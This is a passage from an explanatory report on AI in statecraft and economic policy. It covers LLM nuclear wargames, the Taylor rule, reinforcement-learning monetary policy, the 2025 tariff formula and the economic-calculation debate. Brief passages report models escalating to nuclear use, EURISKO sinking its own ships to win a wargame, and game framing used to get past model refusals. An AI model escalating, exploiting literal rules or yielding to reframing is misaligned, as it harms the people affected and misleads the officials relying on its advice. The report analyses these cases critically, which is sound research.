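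This result is compatible with the nuclear games, because escalation here was a gamble that gained nothing extra on average. But payoffs don't fully explain the models' caution. In a sports scenario with the same odds, they chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind. Words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" seem to have made them more careful. They still took more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In the English border dispute, they matched the opponent's move in 75% of decisions when their state stood to lose territory and in 32% when it stood to gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same tendency in people.

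Elbaum and Panter treat escalation as something users can control. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and varied the temperature and the prompt. Temperature is a setting that governs how often a model picks less likely words, and lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. When the prompt required the model to write private notes on how to reduce risk before it acted, the score fell to 2.76, and nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across ten ordinary runs, disappeared. Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the score by only 8%.

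They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation is not a fixed trait. But they tested one small model in one scenario, and their score does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a government that gave up everything it cared about could score very well. A system that fewer than 50 words can calm this easily may also be easy to provoke with a similarly short text.

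*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students at American universities. Everyone worked through the same four simulations, three about international disputes and one about a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. The models and the students both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified theirs by appealing to stability, economic interests and cooperation.

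Agreement in the second round fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what random guessing among three to six options would produce. The instructions may explain some of the drop, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the published prompt asked the models for both rounds at once.

### One model in four tests

GPT-5.2 took part in four of these studies, and its results show how much the design matters.

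| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's results |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's nuclear games | Lead a state through a whole crisis against another model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state in a single decision | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a game that a launch would win | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
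| Solopova and colleagues | Pick economic, security and political measures | Matched the students' choices 46% of the time, then 33% |

The first two results differ partly because one is a rate per piece of advice and the other is a rate per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or nearly half. A low rate per piece of advice can therefore add up to a high risk over a long crisis. Repeated decisions alone do not account for nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, so his scenarios and rules must have mattered as well.

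The game's payoffs explain much of the remaining behavior. In Touchent's game, a launch guarantees victory and carries no penalty, so a model that launches is playing correctly by the rules. It is still worrying that the model did not factor in the loss of human life on its own when the rules left it out. But a launch in this game is weak evidence of what the same model would advise if the other side could strike back.

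### What a game can show about a crisis

Touchent presented the task as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore reflect how models play a game, and a president who asked a plain question might get a refusal. A model may also treat an invented country as fiction, in which extreme actions are normal. Jensen and colleagues named real states and found that nuclear use was rare, which fits this explanation, but their questions differed from the games in too many other ways to prove it. The game results still matter for real decisions, because a planner could easily describe a real problem as an exercise and get the answer a model would give in a game.

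Leaders in a real crisis can also be afraid. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models that learned about nuclear war from texts may lack anything equivalent. He adds that the human record covers only eighty years of nuclear weapons, and that people's restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

Judging the models fairly requires people's answers to the same questions, and there are very few. Payne's and Touchent's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Solopova's participants were students. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, Lamparth's group found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that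 the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario.

All these results also become outdated quickly, because companies often change their models. Claude Sonnet 4 had been in use for at least six months when Payne published his nuclear games. Comparing Rivera's results with Payne's can't show a trend across models, because the two studies also used different tests. To find a trend, researchers would have to run the same test on each new generation.

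### Why wording matters more than the average

The stability of a model's advice matters more than whether it leans towards war or peace on average. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of ten. It looks cautious on average, but an official who asks once might get the exception and have no way of knowing. Lowering the temperature would make the model repeat the same answer more often, but would not make that answer more likely to be right. The answer could also still change with the prompt's language or the addition of a sentence about national survival.

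People are sensitive to wording too, as Kahneman and Tversky showed, and advisers often contradict each other, but a minister can question an adviser and learn over the years when to discount what they say. A model's written reasons for its answer may not help much. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a large set of nuclear strikes as "controlled", and in Solopova's simulations the models used cooperative language while choosing more severe actions.

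A government could reduce the problem by asking the same question many times, in different words and languages, and giving decision-makers all the answers. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers do something similar. If the answers included both talks and a nuclear threat, decision-makers would at least know that the model's recommendations were inconsistent.

### Skills that nobody has tested well

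Most of these tests concern the use of force, although most foreign policy does not. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects from 2018 to April 2026. They found 12 papers that evaluate AI in statecraft, seven of which use stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The true number is probably higher, because they screened mainly titles and abstracts and governments may have secret tests.

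AI models have done well in some games that simulate relations between states. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues reported human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. But the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, while states in real negotiations can change the rules or dissolve the institutions that enforce them, and often disagree about what would count as success.

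Pozniak and Sania point out that researchers rarely test whether a system can build trust, manage emotions or show cultural sensitivity, or whether an agreement lasts. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of a diplomat's skill, such as deciding the order in which to offer concessions and what to do when talks stall. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues illustrates this limitation. When the team reran a sample of the arms control questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation, as a diplomat often would.

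Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on narrow tasks instead of asking whether they are good at foreign policy. A system might map what each party to a dispute wants, flag ambiguous clauses in a draft treaty, or track whether a state is keeping to an agreement. Experts could check much of this work against documents. Pozniak and Sania also want researchers to compare people working alone, models working alone, and the two working together. The last arrangement is the closest to how governments use these systems now, and none of the crisis simulations described here included it.

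## Could an algorithm set interest rates, taxes and spending?

Formulas already set some taxes and benefits, and legislators wrote them into law long before anyone proposed using an AI model to set a budget. Interest rates are a harder case. Economists have had a workable formula since 1993, but no major central bank sets rates by it alone.

### Automatic taxes and benefits

American Social Security pensions rise each year in line with a consumer price index. Congress chose the formula in the 1970s, and no official has had to decide the increase since. This is the fourth level of delegation because a computer calculates and pays each increase.

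Other formulas respond to recessions. An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that cushions a downturn without any new decision. Suppose a worker who earns $4,000 a month pays $800 of it in tax. If she loses her job, she stops paying the tax and might receive $1,600 a month in unemployment benefit, so her after-tax income halves instead of disappearing and she cuts her spending by less. If a million people are in her position, the government puts an extra $2.4 billion a month into the economy without a vote. The economist John Taylor, in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993), counts these stabilisers as a kind of policy, but adds that legislators often change them by accident, for example when they alter how steeply tax rates rise with income for reasons unrelated to recessions.

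A badly designed automatic rule can make a recession worse. In the summer of 1990, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law in the United States required across-the-board spending cuts if the budget deficit exceeded a fixed target, whatever the cause. Automatic stabilisers, such as unemployment benefits, would have widened the deficit as the economy slowed, and the law would then have cut spending. Congress had to decide which rule should take priority, and it revised the law that year so that the targets moved with the economy.

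### The Taylor rule

A central bank raises its interest rate to make borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and price rises but also costs jobs. Taylor proposed a policy rule for setting the rate:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

- *i* is the interest rate that the rule recommends. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans.
- *r** is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that suits an economy running at its normal level.
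- *π* is inflation over the past year.
- *π** is the inflation target.
- *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its trend.

Suppose *r** and *π** are both 2%, inflation is 4% and output is 1% below trend. The rule gives 2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1), or 6.5%. If inflation were at its target and output on trend, it would give 4%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

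Choosing the weights involves deciding whom to protect. If the weight on output rises from 0.5 to 1, the rule sets a rate of 6.0% for the same economy. The lower rate helps people who might otherwise lose their jobs, but inflation may last longer and erode other people's savings and wages. Better data cannot show which group should matter more. Taylor chose 0.5 for both weights partly because round numbers are easy to discuss, and he reported that economists had not agreed on the right size.

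The rule also depends on estimates of *r** and trend output, because nobody can observe either directly. If output in the example were really 1% above trend, the correct rate under the original weights would be 7.5%. According to a Bank for International Settlements paper described in Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher*, the AI boom is making these estimates harder because it raises demand now and may raise productive capacity later. A similar problem arose in the late 1990s. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, now chairman of the Federal Reserve, credits former chairman Alan Greenspan with keeping policy looser than mechanical rules implied while productivity rose and prices stayed stable.

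Taylor's formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve did between 1987 and 1992, except in the period after the 1987 stock market crash. Yet Taylor wrote that operating such a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". He suggested that staff include the interest rate it implied in the briefing papers for each meeting. According to Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland, the Federal Reserve has published the rates implied by several rules, including Taylor's, in its twice-yearly report on monetary policy since 2017. This is decision support, since officials can ignore the rules.

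### Promises that a government is tempted to break

The Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve* reported that a surprising number of economists would say the economy would do better if a simple rule replaced the officials who set interest rates.

Their best argument comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never build a dam there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dam. A government that always did the best thing in the circumstances would therefore get the result it wanted to avoid, even if its officials were neither foolish nor corrupt.

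Inflation works in a similar way in their model. Unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, because firms and workers have already agreed wages and prices. In a hypothetical economy, normal unemployment is 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. The central bank wants to minimise a loss equal to inflation squared plus eight times unemployment.

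| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 36 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 44 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 48 |

The bank does better by choosing 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 2%, so the loss is 44. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 40.

A more intelligent decision-maker would not escape this trap, because it arises even when officials know exactly what their actions will do and agree on the aim, as Kydland and Prescott assume. An AI system that chose the best rate afresh at every meeting would also choose 2%, and the public would expect it to. A commitment not to reconsider helps, and either a program that nobody can override or a statute could provide one. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that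 take effect only after a two-year delay.

They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when an official broke them. This counts against using a complex AI model for the purpose, because if people can't tell what the model is supposed to do, they can't tell whether somebody has tampered with it.

The argument assumes that people predict policy at least roughly, and Kydland and Prescott admitted that economists still disagreed about how rational such forecasts are. A program also binds a government only if the government cannot easily rewrite it. The problem extends beyond central banks to taxation. Kydland and Prescott point out that a tax on oil companies' "excessive" profits cannot change investments the companies have already made, so governments are tempted to impose one. But companies that expect such a tax will invest less in new sources of oil.

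### When events fall outside the formula

The case for discretion rests on events that nobody foresaw when a rule was written. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and by mid-October the price of oil had risen from $21 to $46 a barrel. Taken literally, the Taylor rule called for higher interest rates, because prices would rise in the short run by more than output fell. Taylor thought that raising rates would have been a mistake. The price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, which suggested that the shock would pass, and higher rates would have harmed an already slow economy for little benefit.

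A more elaborate rule could include oil contracts, but the next shock might come from somewhere else. After the 1987 crash, banks risked running short of cash, so the Federal Reserve supplied more. In 2026, war pushed up energy prices, and staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) raised their inflation projections for that year and the next and cut their growth projections. No formula can determine from those revisions alone how long the war will last.

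People also change their behaviour when policy changes. A model built from past data describes how firms and households acted under past policies, and those patterns can break down once the government starts to rely on them. This problem is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. Suppose records show that firms buy more machines when a recession brings a temporary tax credit, so the government programs a computer to grant the credit whenever output falls. Firms soon learn to wait for the credit at the first sign of trouble, and the delayed purchases deepen the downturn. Kydland and Prescott simulated policies of this general kind and found that attempts at stabilisation sometimes made a stable economy unstable.

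Officials who rely on a model of past behaviour make the same mistake, so the critique does not clearly favour discretion. Kydland and Prescott used it to argue for fixed rules. But the critique does mean that someone must notice when a rule has stopped working and have the power to change it. The obvious compromise is a rule with an emergency override, but a government that can override a rule during a war may also be tempted to do so before an election.

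### Letting a machine learn the policy

Programmers can use reinforcement learning, in which a computer finds a rule by trial and error, instead of writing the rule themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) tests nine such methods against the Taylor rule.

They first built a simulated economy from American data for 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, simple linear equations calculate inflation, unemployment and the output gap from their previous values and the interest rate, and add random shocks. In the standard version, the learning program can raise the rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone. A run lasts up to 80 quarters. The loss in each quarter is:

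(π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²

Here *u* is the unemployment rate and Δ*i* is the change in the interest rate. Missing the inflation target by two points carries a penalty of 4, while the same miss on unemployment carries a penalty of 2. Because the gaps are squared, unemployment of 2.5% gets the same penalty as 6.5%, though most people looking for work would prefer the lower rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are somewhat arbitrary.

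Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, scored best. It divides the possible conditions of the economy into 1,512 groups and keeps a running estimate of how well each move turns out in each group. The main results cover six of the nine learning methods, two versions of the Taylor rule and a policy of never changing the rate. Scores are negative because they add up losses, with later quarters counting slightly less.

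| Policy | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −615.13 | 309.58 |
| Taylor rule | −682.65 | 501.93 |
| Never changing the rate | −715.20 | 408.66 |
| SARSA, the worst learning method | −786.23 | 447.11 |

Q-learning's average score is about 68 points higher than the Taylor rule's, but its scores typically varied by about 310 points from one run to another, so chance affected the scores far more than the choice between these two policies. Wang and colleagues ran each method 100 to 200 times. If the runs were independent, the difference between the averages is also doubtful, because it is only about 1.1 to 1.6 times its standard error and researchers usually look for about two. Doing nothing for 20 years scored higher than two of the six learning methods, one by less than a point.

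Even a larger lead would be weak evidence about real policy. The programs were trained and tested in the same simulated economy, whose equations never change. As Lucas warned, real firms and workers would learn how the program sets rates and adjust, which nobody in the simulation can do. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods are not ready to guide monetary policy directly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds the same weakness across the field. The methods depend on accurate simulators, and they can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

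### Predicting the Federal Reserve

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used copies of the language model GPT-4o to imitate the committee that sets American interest rates. One copy read market prices, another drafted three options, and three more played committee members who debated and voted. The best version correctly predicted 93.75% of the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024.

That is 15 out of 16 meetings, a sample so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of the 16, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56%. FedSight also received the odds that financial markets implied for each outcome, which may explain much of its accuracy.

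GPT-4o's training data may have included news reports about these meetings, which would have given it some of the answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that their system reasons from the data available at the time and outperforms models that rely only on their training data. This suggests that the extra data helped, but does not rule out that some answers also came from the training data.

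More importantly, the 93.75% measures how well FedSight imitates people, whereas Wang's scores at least measure inflation and unemployment. In 2021 a perfect imitator would have kept rates near zero while inflation climbed to 7%, because the Federal Reserve did. FedSight also could not simply replace the committee it predicts, because it uses traders' bets on the rate decision as an input. If FedSight set the rate, those bets would be predictions of its own decision.

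### What central banks do now

Central banks use machine learning mainly to inform the people who decide. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and two other ECB economists, 2026) provides the clearest official example. Since the end of 2022, the ECB has used a model called a quantile regression forest when preparing monetary policy. The model uses 60 variables, including wages, costs and the prices that firms expect to charge.

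The model consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods into groups with similar conditions. It uses how inflation moved in the periods most like the present to produce a range of likely outcomes instead of a single forecast. ECB staff compare this range with their official projection. If the projection is near the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to be higher than they expect.

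In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the model's range was above the official projection for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. Inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than that projection. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single year and comes from economists who work on the model. Staff also updated the model several times a quarter, while the official projections were updated once, so the model's later forecasts used newer data.

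The model doesn't recommend an interest rate, so it belongs to the lowest level of delegation. Other central banks describe similar uses. According to Cingari, the Bundesbank has a model that evaluates euro area central banks' public statements. The Bank of Canada uses AI to help monitor payments and a software robot to file documents. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, support wider use there but warn that relying too much on automated decisions could damage public trust.

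### Should AI go further?

Jon Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, distinguishes routine work from crises in his 2023 column *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*. He accepts that AI could do much of a central bank's daily work better than people, including checking whether banks follow detailed rules. These tasks have clear aims and happen often. But a financial crisis or a sudden surge in inflation may happen once in an official's career, so a model has few examples to learn from.

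One reply is that officials have little experience of crises either, while a model can learn from those in every country with records. That helps if the next crisis resembles an old one, but a basic forest model like the ECB's cannot predict inflation outside the range in its training data.

Danielsson also worries about what a machine will do when its instructions leave something out. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre better. A human admiral would know not to do this without being told. Modern language models pick up many such unstated rules from the vast amount of human writing they learn from, so the example is less telling than it was. But the problem remains. In the simulated crises, models launched nuclear weapons because the rules rewarded it.

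He also objects that an AI system has only one view of the world, while a committee combines several. FedSight's members debate and vote, but they are all copies of one model with different instructions, and they probably share its blind spots. A real committee can include someone who lived through a banking collapse and someone who thinks the central bank's main economic model is wrong.

Finally, Danielsson argues that an AI system cannot explain its decisions or answer for them, whereas legislators can question a central banker and a government can dismiss one. How opaque a system is depends at least partly on its design. Anyone can calculate the Taylor rule by hand, and the ECB's model can show which variables are driving its forecast. But it is easier to explain why inflation might rise than to justify how many jobs to sacrifice to stop it, and somebody would still have to answer for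 that choice. Whether appointed central bankers have enough democratic authority to make it is a separate question.

Danielsson concedes that people make mistakes more often than AI does. His argument is based on how bad AI's rare mistakes could be, which is impossible to judge from its average performance in normal times.

### The 2025 tariff formula

In April 2025 the United States used a very simple formula to set taxes on imports from most of the world. President Trump had promised "reciprocal" tariffs to match other countries' trade barriers. The administration instead calculated a figure for each country from its trade in goods with the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's 'Reciprocal' Tariff Formula Is All About Trade Deficits* (2025) explains:

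(m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here *m* is American imports from the country and *x* is American exports to it. ε is how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is how much a tariff raises those prices. The administration set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they have no effect, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out.

In 2024 the United States imported $605.8 billion of goods from the European Union and had a deficit of $235.6 billion. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 39%, which the administration presented as the barrier American goods faced in Europe. The EU's actual average tariff, weighted by trade, was 2.7%. The administration halved the 39% and announced a tariff of 20% on the EU. Canada and Mexico were exempt, but nearly every other country faced a tariff of at least 10%, including those that bought more from the United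 States than they sold to it.

The result depends heavily on ε and φ. The American Enterprise Institute's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) argues that the value of φ is a mistake. The 0.25 comes from research on shop prices, but the formula needs the effect on prices at the border, which is about 0.945. With that value, no country's tariff would have exceeded 14%, apart from any minimum, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs*. However, recent estimates put ε closer to 2 than 4 in the long run, and using 2 would double every result.

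| Values used for the EU | Calculated barrier | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4, φ = 0.25 (the official choice) | 39% | 20% |
| ε = 4, φ = 0.945 | 10% | 5%, raised to the 10% minimum |
| ε = 2, φ = 0.25 | 78% | 39% |

Even with these numbers corrected, the formula would still treat any deficit in goods as evidence of unfair barriers. AEI's economists note that deficits also depend on geography, supply chains, investment flows and what each country is good at producing. The formula also leaves out services, as PolitiFact's *Are other countries cheating the US on trade* observes. Using one rule for so many countries applied the same questionable assumption to all of them, even though it looked impartial.

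Some people suspected that a chatbot had written the formula. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) cites a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested something similar when users asked for an easy way to solve trade deficits. This is weak evidence, because a person could easily think of dividing a deficit by imports too. Nobody has established that a chatbot was involved, and the formula would have the same faults either way.

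The formula's simplicity had the advantage of making it easy to check. Within a day of the announcement, *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math* (Confino, 2025) reported that the calculation worked for every country on the list, and critics could then test each part of it. Eric Loomis could not test the weights in his risk score because they were secret.

The formula also did not account for how other governments might respond. *Making America Great Again*, a study of the tariffs' economic effects, estimates that American welfare would fall by up to 3.4% if other countries retaliated in the way that best served their own interests. In the following months, the administration went back to bargaining with individual governments. The US Trade Representative's page on the formula, *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, now also lists the agreements reached with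 the European Union and Japan.

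## Could a machine plan a whole economy?

A computer could do the arithmetic for a simplified national plan, but nobody has shown that it could obtain the facts a real plan needs. An interest-rate rule sets a single price and leaves firms and households to decide what to make and buy. A machine that planned the whole economy would have to decide how much steel, bread and housing to produce, by which methods, and for whom. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any planner could do this well. Friedrich Hayek also objected that central planning endangers freedom.

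### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every mine, machine and factory. People there can still trade consumer goods, so those goods have prices. A teetotaller, for example, can swap his beer ration for something else. But machines have no price, because the state owns them all and never buys or sells them.

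Suppose the state wants more electricity and can either dam a river or extend a coal mine. The dam needs more concrete and the mine needs more labour. Planners can count tonnes of concrete and hours of work, but they can't tell which option is cheaper unless they know what the concrete and labour could have produced elsewhere. Market prices give a rough answer, because they reflect what other producers would pay for the same materials.

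Mises accepted that people can choose 1,000 hectolitres of wine over 500 of oil without any calculation. The difficulty is finding the least wasteful way to produce the wine when most factories make goods for other factories. Without prices for those goods, he concluded, rational production becomes "completely impossible".

### Lange's planning board and his computer

The best-known reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who proposed in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that a planning board set the missing prices itself. According to Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, households would spend their income and choose their jobs as in a free market. The state would own the firms and tell managers to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if firms wanted more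 than there was, and lower it if steel piled up. Repeated corrections should eventually bring supply and demand into balance.

Lange was also answering Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who had argued that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy. His board did not need to solve them, because it would find the answer by trial and error. In 1967, Lange wrote that answering Hayek and Robbins had become much simpler, since a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". He now described the market as an old-fashioned computing device that works slowly, causes business cycles on the way to its answer and may never reach it. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that socialist countries already used markets to distribute consumer goods.

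Lange thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, which markets handle badly. Prices reflect current conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. For example, nobody wanted television sets until there was a television industry.

### Hayek and the knowledge problem

Hayek raised an objection that faster computers do not overcome in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), more than twenty years before Lange made his claim about computers. He accepted that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but nobody ever has them all. A manager knows that one of his machines stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty. Central statistics lose such facts because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

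Hayek thought that prices let people use knowledge they do not have. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. They don't need to know which of the two happened. He did not claim that prices adjust perfectly. He also said that every firm and household plans, so the dispute was about whether one authority should do it for everybody.

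### A plan for ploughs and stoves

A planner has to compute the best plan, obtain the facts that go into it, and give people a reason to report those facts honestly. A planner can solve the computing problem and still fail, as a small hypothetical example shows.

A country has 100 tonnes of steel. A plough takes one tonne and a stove takes two. For both goods, the first one made is worth 99 points to the public, the second 98, and so on down. If *p* is the number of ploughs and *s* the number of stoves, the planner must maximise their total value while keeping *p* + 2*s* within 100. In the best plan, the last tonne is worth the same in either use:

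100 − p = (100 − s) / 2

The solution is 60 ploughs and 20 stoves. The sixtieth plough is worth 40 points, and the twentieth stove is worth 80, or 40 per tonne. The country would therefore lose 40 points if it had one tonne less steel. This is the implicit price of steel, or its shadow price, and the planner has found it without anyone buying or selling steel. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed a general method for calculating such prices. They partly answer Mises, because a planner can use them to compare uses of steel without a market. Hayek's objection still stands, since he said that even an all-knowing planner would need numbers of this kind.

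Now suppose the manager of the stove works discovers that he can make a stove from one tonne by using a thinner plate, but nobody in the planning office knows this.

| What happens | Ploughs | Stoves | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager follows the old plan and leaves 20 tonnes unused | 60 | 20 | 5,960 |
| The manager uses all 40 tonnes he received | 60 | 40 | 7,350 |
| The plough works also gives up 10 tonnes to the stove works | 50 | 50 | 7,450 |

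The old plan now produces a fifth less value than the country could have had, even though the computer made no mistake. Letting the manager use his own judgement recovers most of that loss. To recover the rest, the plough works must use less steel, but its staff don't know about the thinner plate.

Lange's original board would cope with this. At a price of 40, the stove works would now order 60 tonnes and the plough works another 60. The board would see a shortage and raise the price to 50, and each works would then order 50 tonnes. The board would not need to know why demand had risen. Lange's computer would keep printing the old plan until somebody entered the new figure. Lange gave up the part of his scheme that used local knowledge when he replaced the board's trial and error with equations.

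The manager may also prefer not to report his discovery. If he reports it, his target rises from 20 stoves to 50 but his steel rises only from 40 tonnes to 50, so he loses the spare steel that protects him when a delivery is late. Lange's board has the same problem, because managers still need a reason to follow its pricing rule. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek thought that checking the managers' calculations would take an enormous bureaucracy.

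### What computers can now calculate

Planners usually start from an input-output table, which lists how much of each good goes into making every other good. The total output required, **x**, satisfies **x** = A**x** + **d**, where A is the table and **d** is what final users want. The total is larger than final demand because, for example, making steel uses up coal, and mining coal uses up steel.

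Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, solved this equation on a desktop processor for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, in less than 20 seconds per run. The data were imaginary, and the equation only calculates what is needed to meet a given demand. It doesn't determine which demands to meet. Real economies also have far more products. The Soviet government set 22 million prices, according to Yuri Maltsev's foreword to the same edition of Mises. But a planner could group similar products or use more computers, so Hayek and Robbins's objection about the number of equations is now much weaker.

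Samothrakis, who favours planning, calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid". He proposes that factories report their needs and households report their wants every day, so that a computer can revise the plan every night. This would catch the thinner plate within a day if the manager reported it. The model assumes he would, because it treats cooperation as in everyone's interest.

### Chile's Cybersyn project

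Samothrakis thinks the closest any country has come to automated planning is Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government ran in Chile in the early 1970s. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as a system that collected frequent reports from industry and used statistics to pick out unusual ones. People then decided what to do and passed only some problems up to higher levels.

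Cybersyn worked at the lowest level of delegation, as a way of noticing trouble early. It did not calculate an optimal plan for the Chilean economy or replace managers, so it was more modest than what Lange had in mind and easier to reconcile with Hayek. The project was only partly working when General Pinochet overthrew Allende in 1973, and the new regime soon dismantled it. It therefore provides little evidence about whether such a system could run an economy for long.

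### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Fernández Salguero also compares planning with markets in a simulation. Each simulated world has 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner's demand figures are off by about 3% on average. It uses an input-output table to work out what every industry should produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output over ten rounds as prices rise and fall. A third system, called the meta-market, has smoother prices and larger reserves against shortages. A separate part of the program adds up eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, using 25 sets of weights.

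| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm in ten initial worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average harm in five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every world and under every set of weights. An automated search for conditions in which it would lose found none, but it ran for only 18 steps in each type of world.

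Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as proof that planning works better, because the program favours the planner in several ways. It assigns firms to industries at random and lets no new ones enter, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 industries have no firm, while the planner supplies all 150. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does. It gives the planner an only slightly distorted version of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect. The planner won again when the program ran another hundred worlds, but it had the same advantages in all of them.

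The simulation uses no data from a real economy, and neither the planner nor the firms can invent anything. The planner is a single algorithm that takes local information into account, so despite the paper's title, the simulation does not test polycentric planning, in which regions or industries would make some decisions themselves and negotiate over the rest. A fairer test would make firms buy their inputs, let new firms enter, and make the planner rely on reports from people who might lie.

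### The modern case for planning

Large companies already plan on a huge scale. A supermarket chain decides centrally how much rice to send to each shop, and its shops don't bid against each other for it. If a company can do this for thousands of products, a state with better computers might do it for every product in the economy.

Mises had considered a similar argument in 1920. He pointed out that the state-owned enterprises of his day could calculate only because they operated inside a market economy, where they could see what materials cost and copy improvements from private firms. The supermarket chain is in the same position. It can look up the price of rice, and it loses customers if it plans badly. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult and no competitor to reveal its mistakes. Companies have knowledge problems too. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll,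 2026) reviews research on organisations that finds much of what a firm's staff know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, and that passing it up to managers is costly.

Planners today also have far more data than they did in Hayek's time, from shop tills, phones and sensors on machines. Samothrakis argues that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that their habits change slowly enough for machine learning to forecast demand. This is plausible for staples such as rice. Machine learning also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because a model can learn from records of skilled work what the worker could not have written down.

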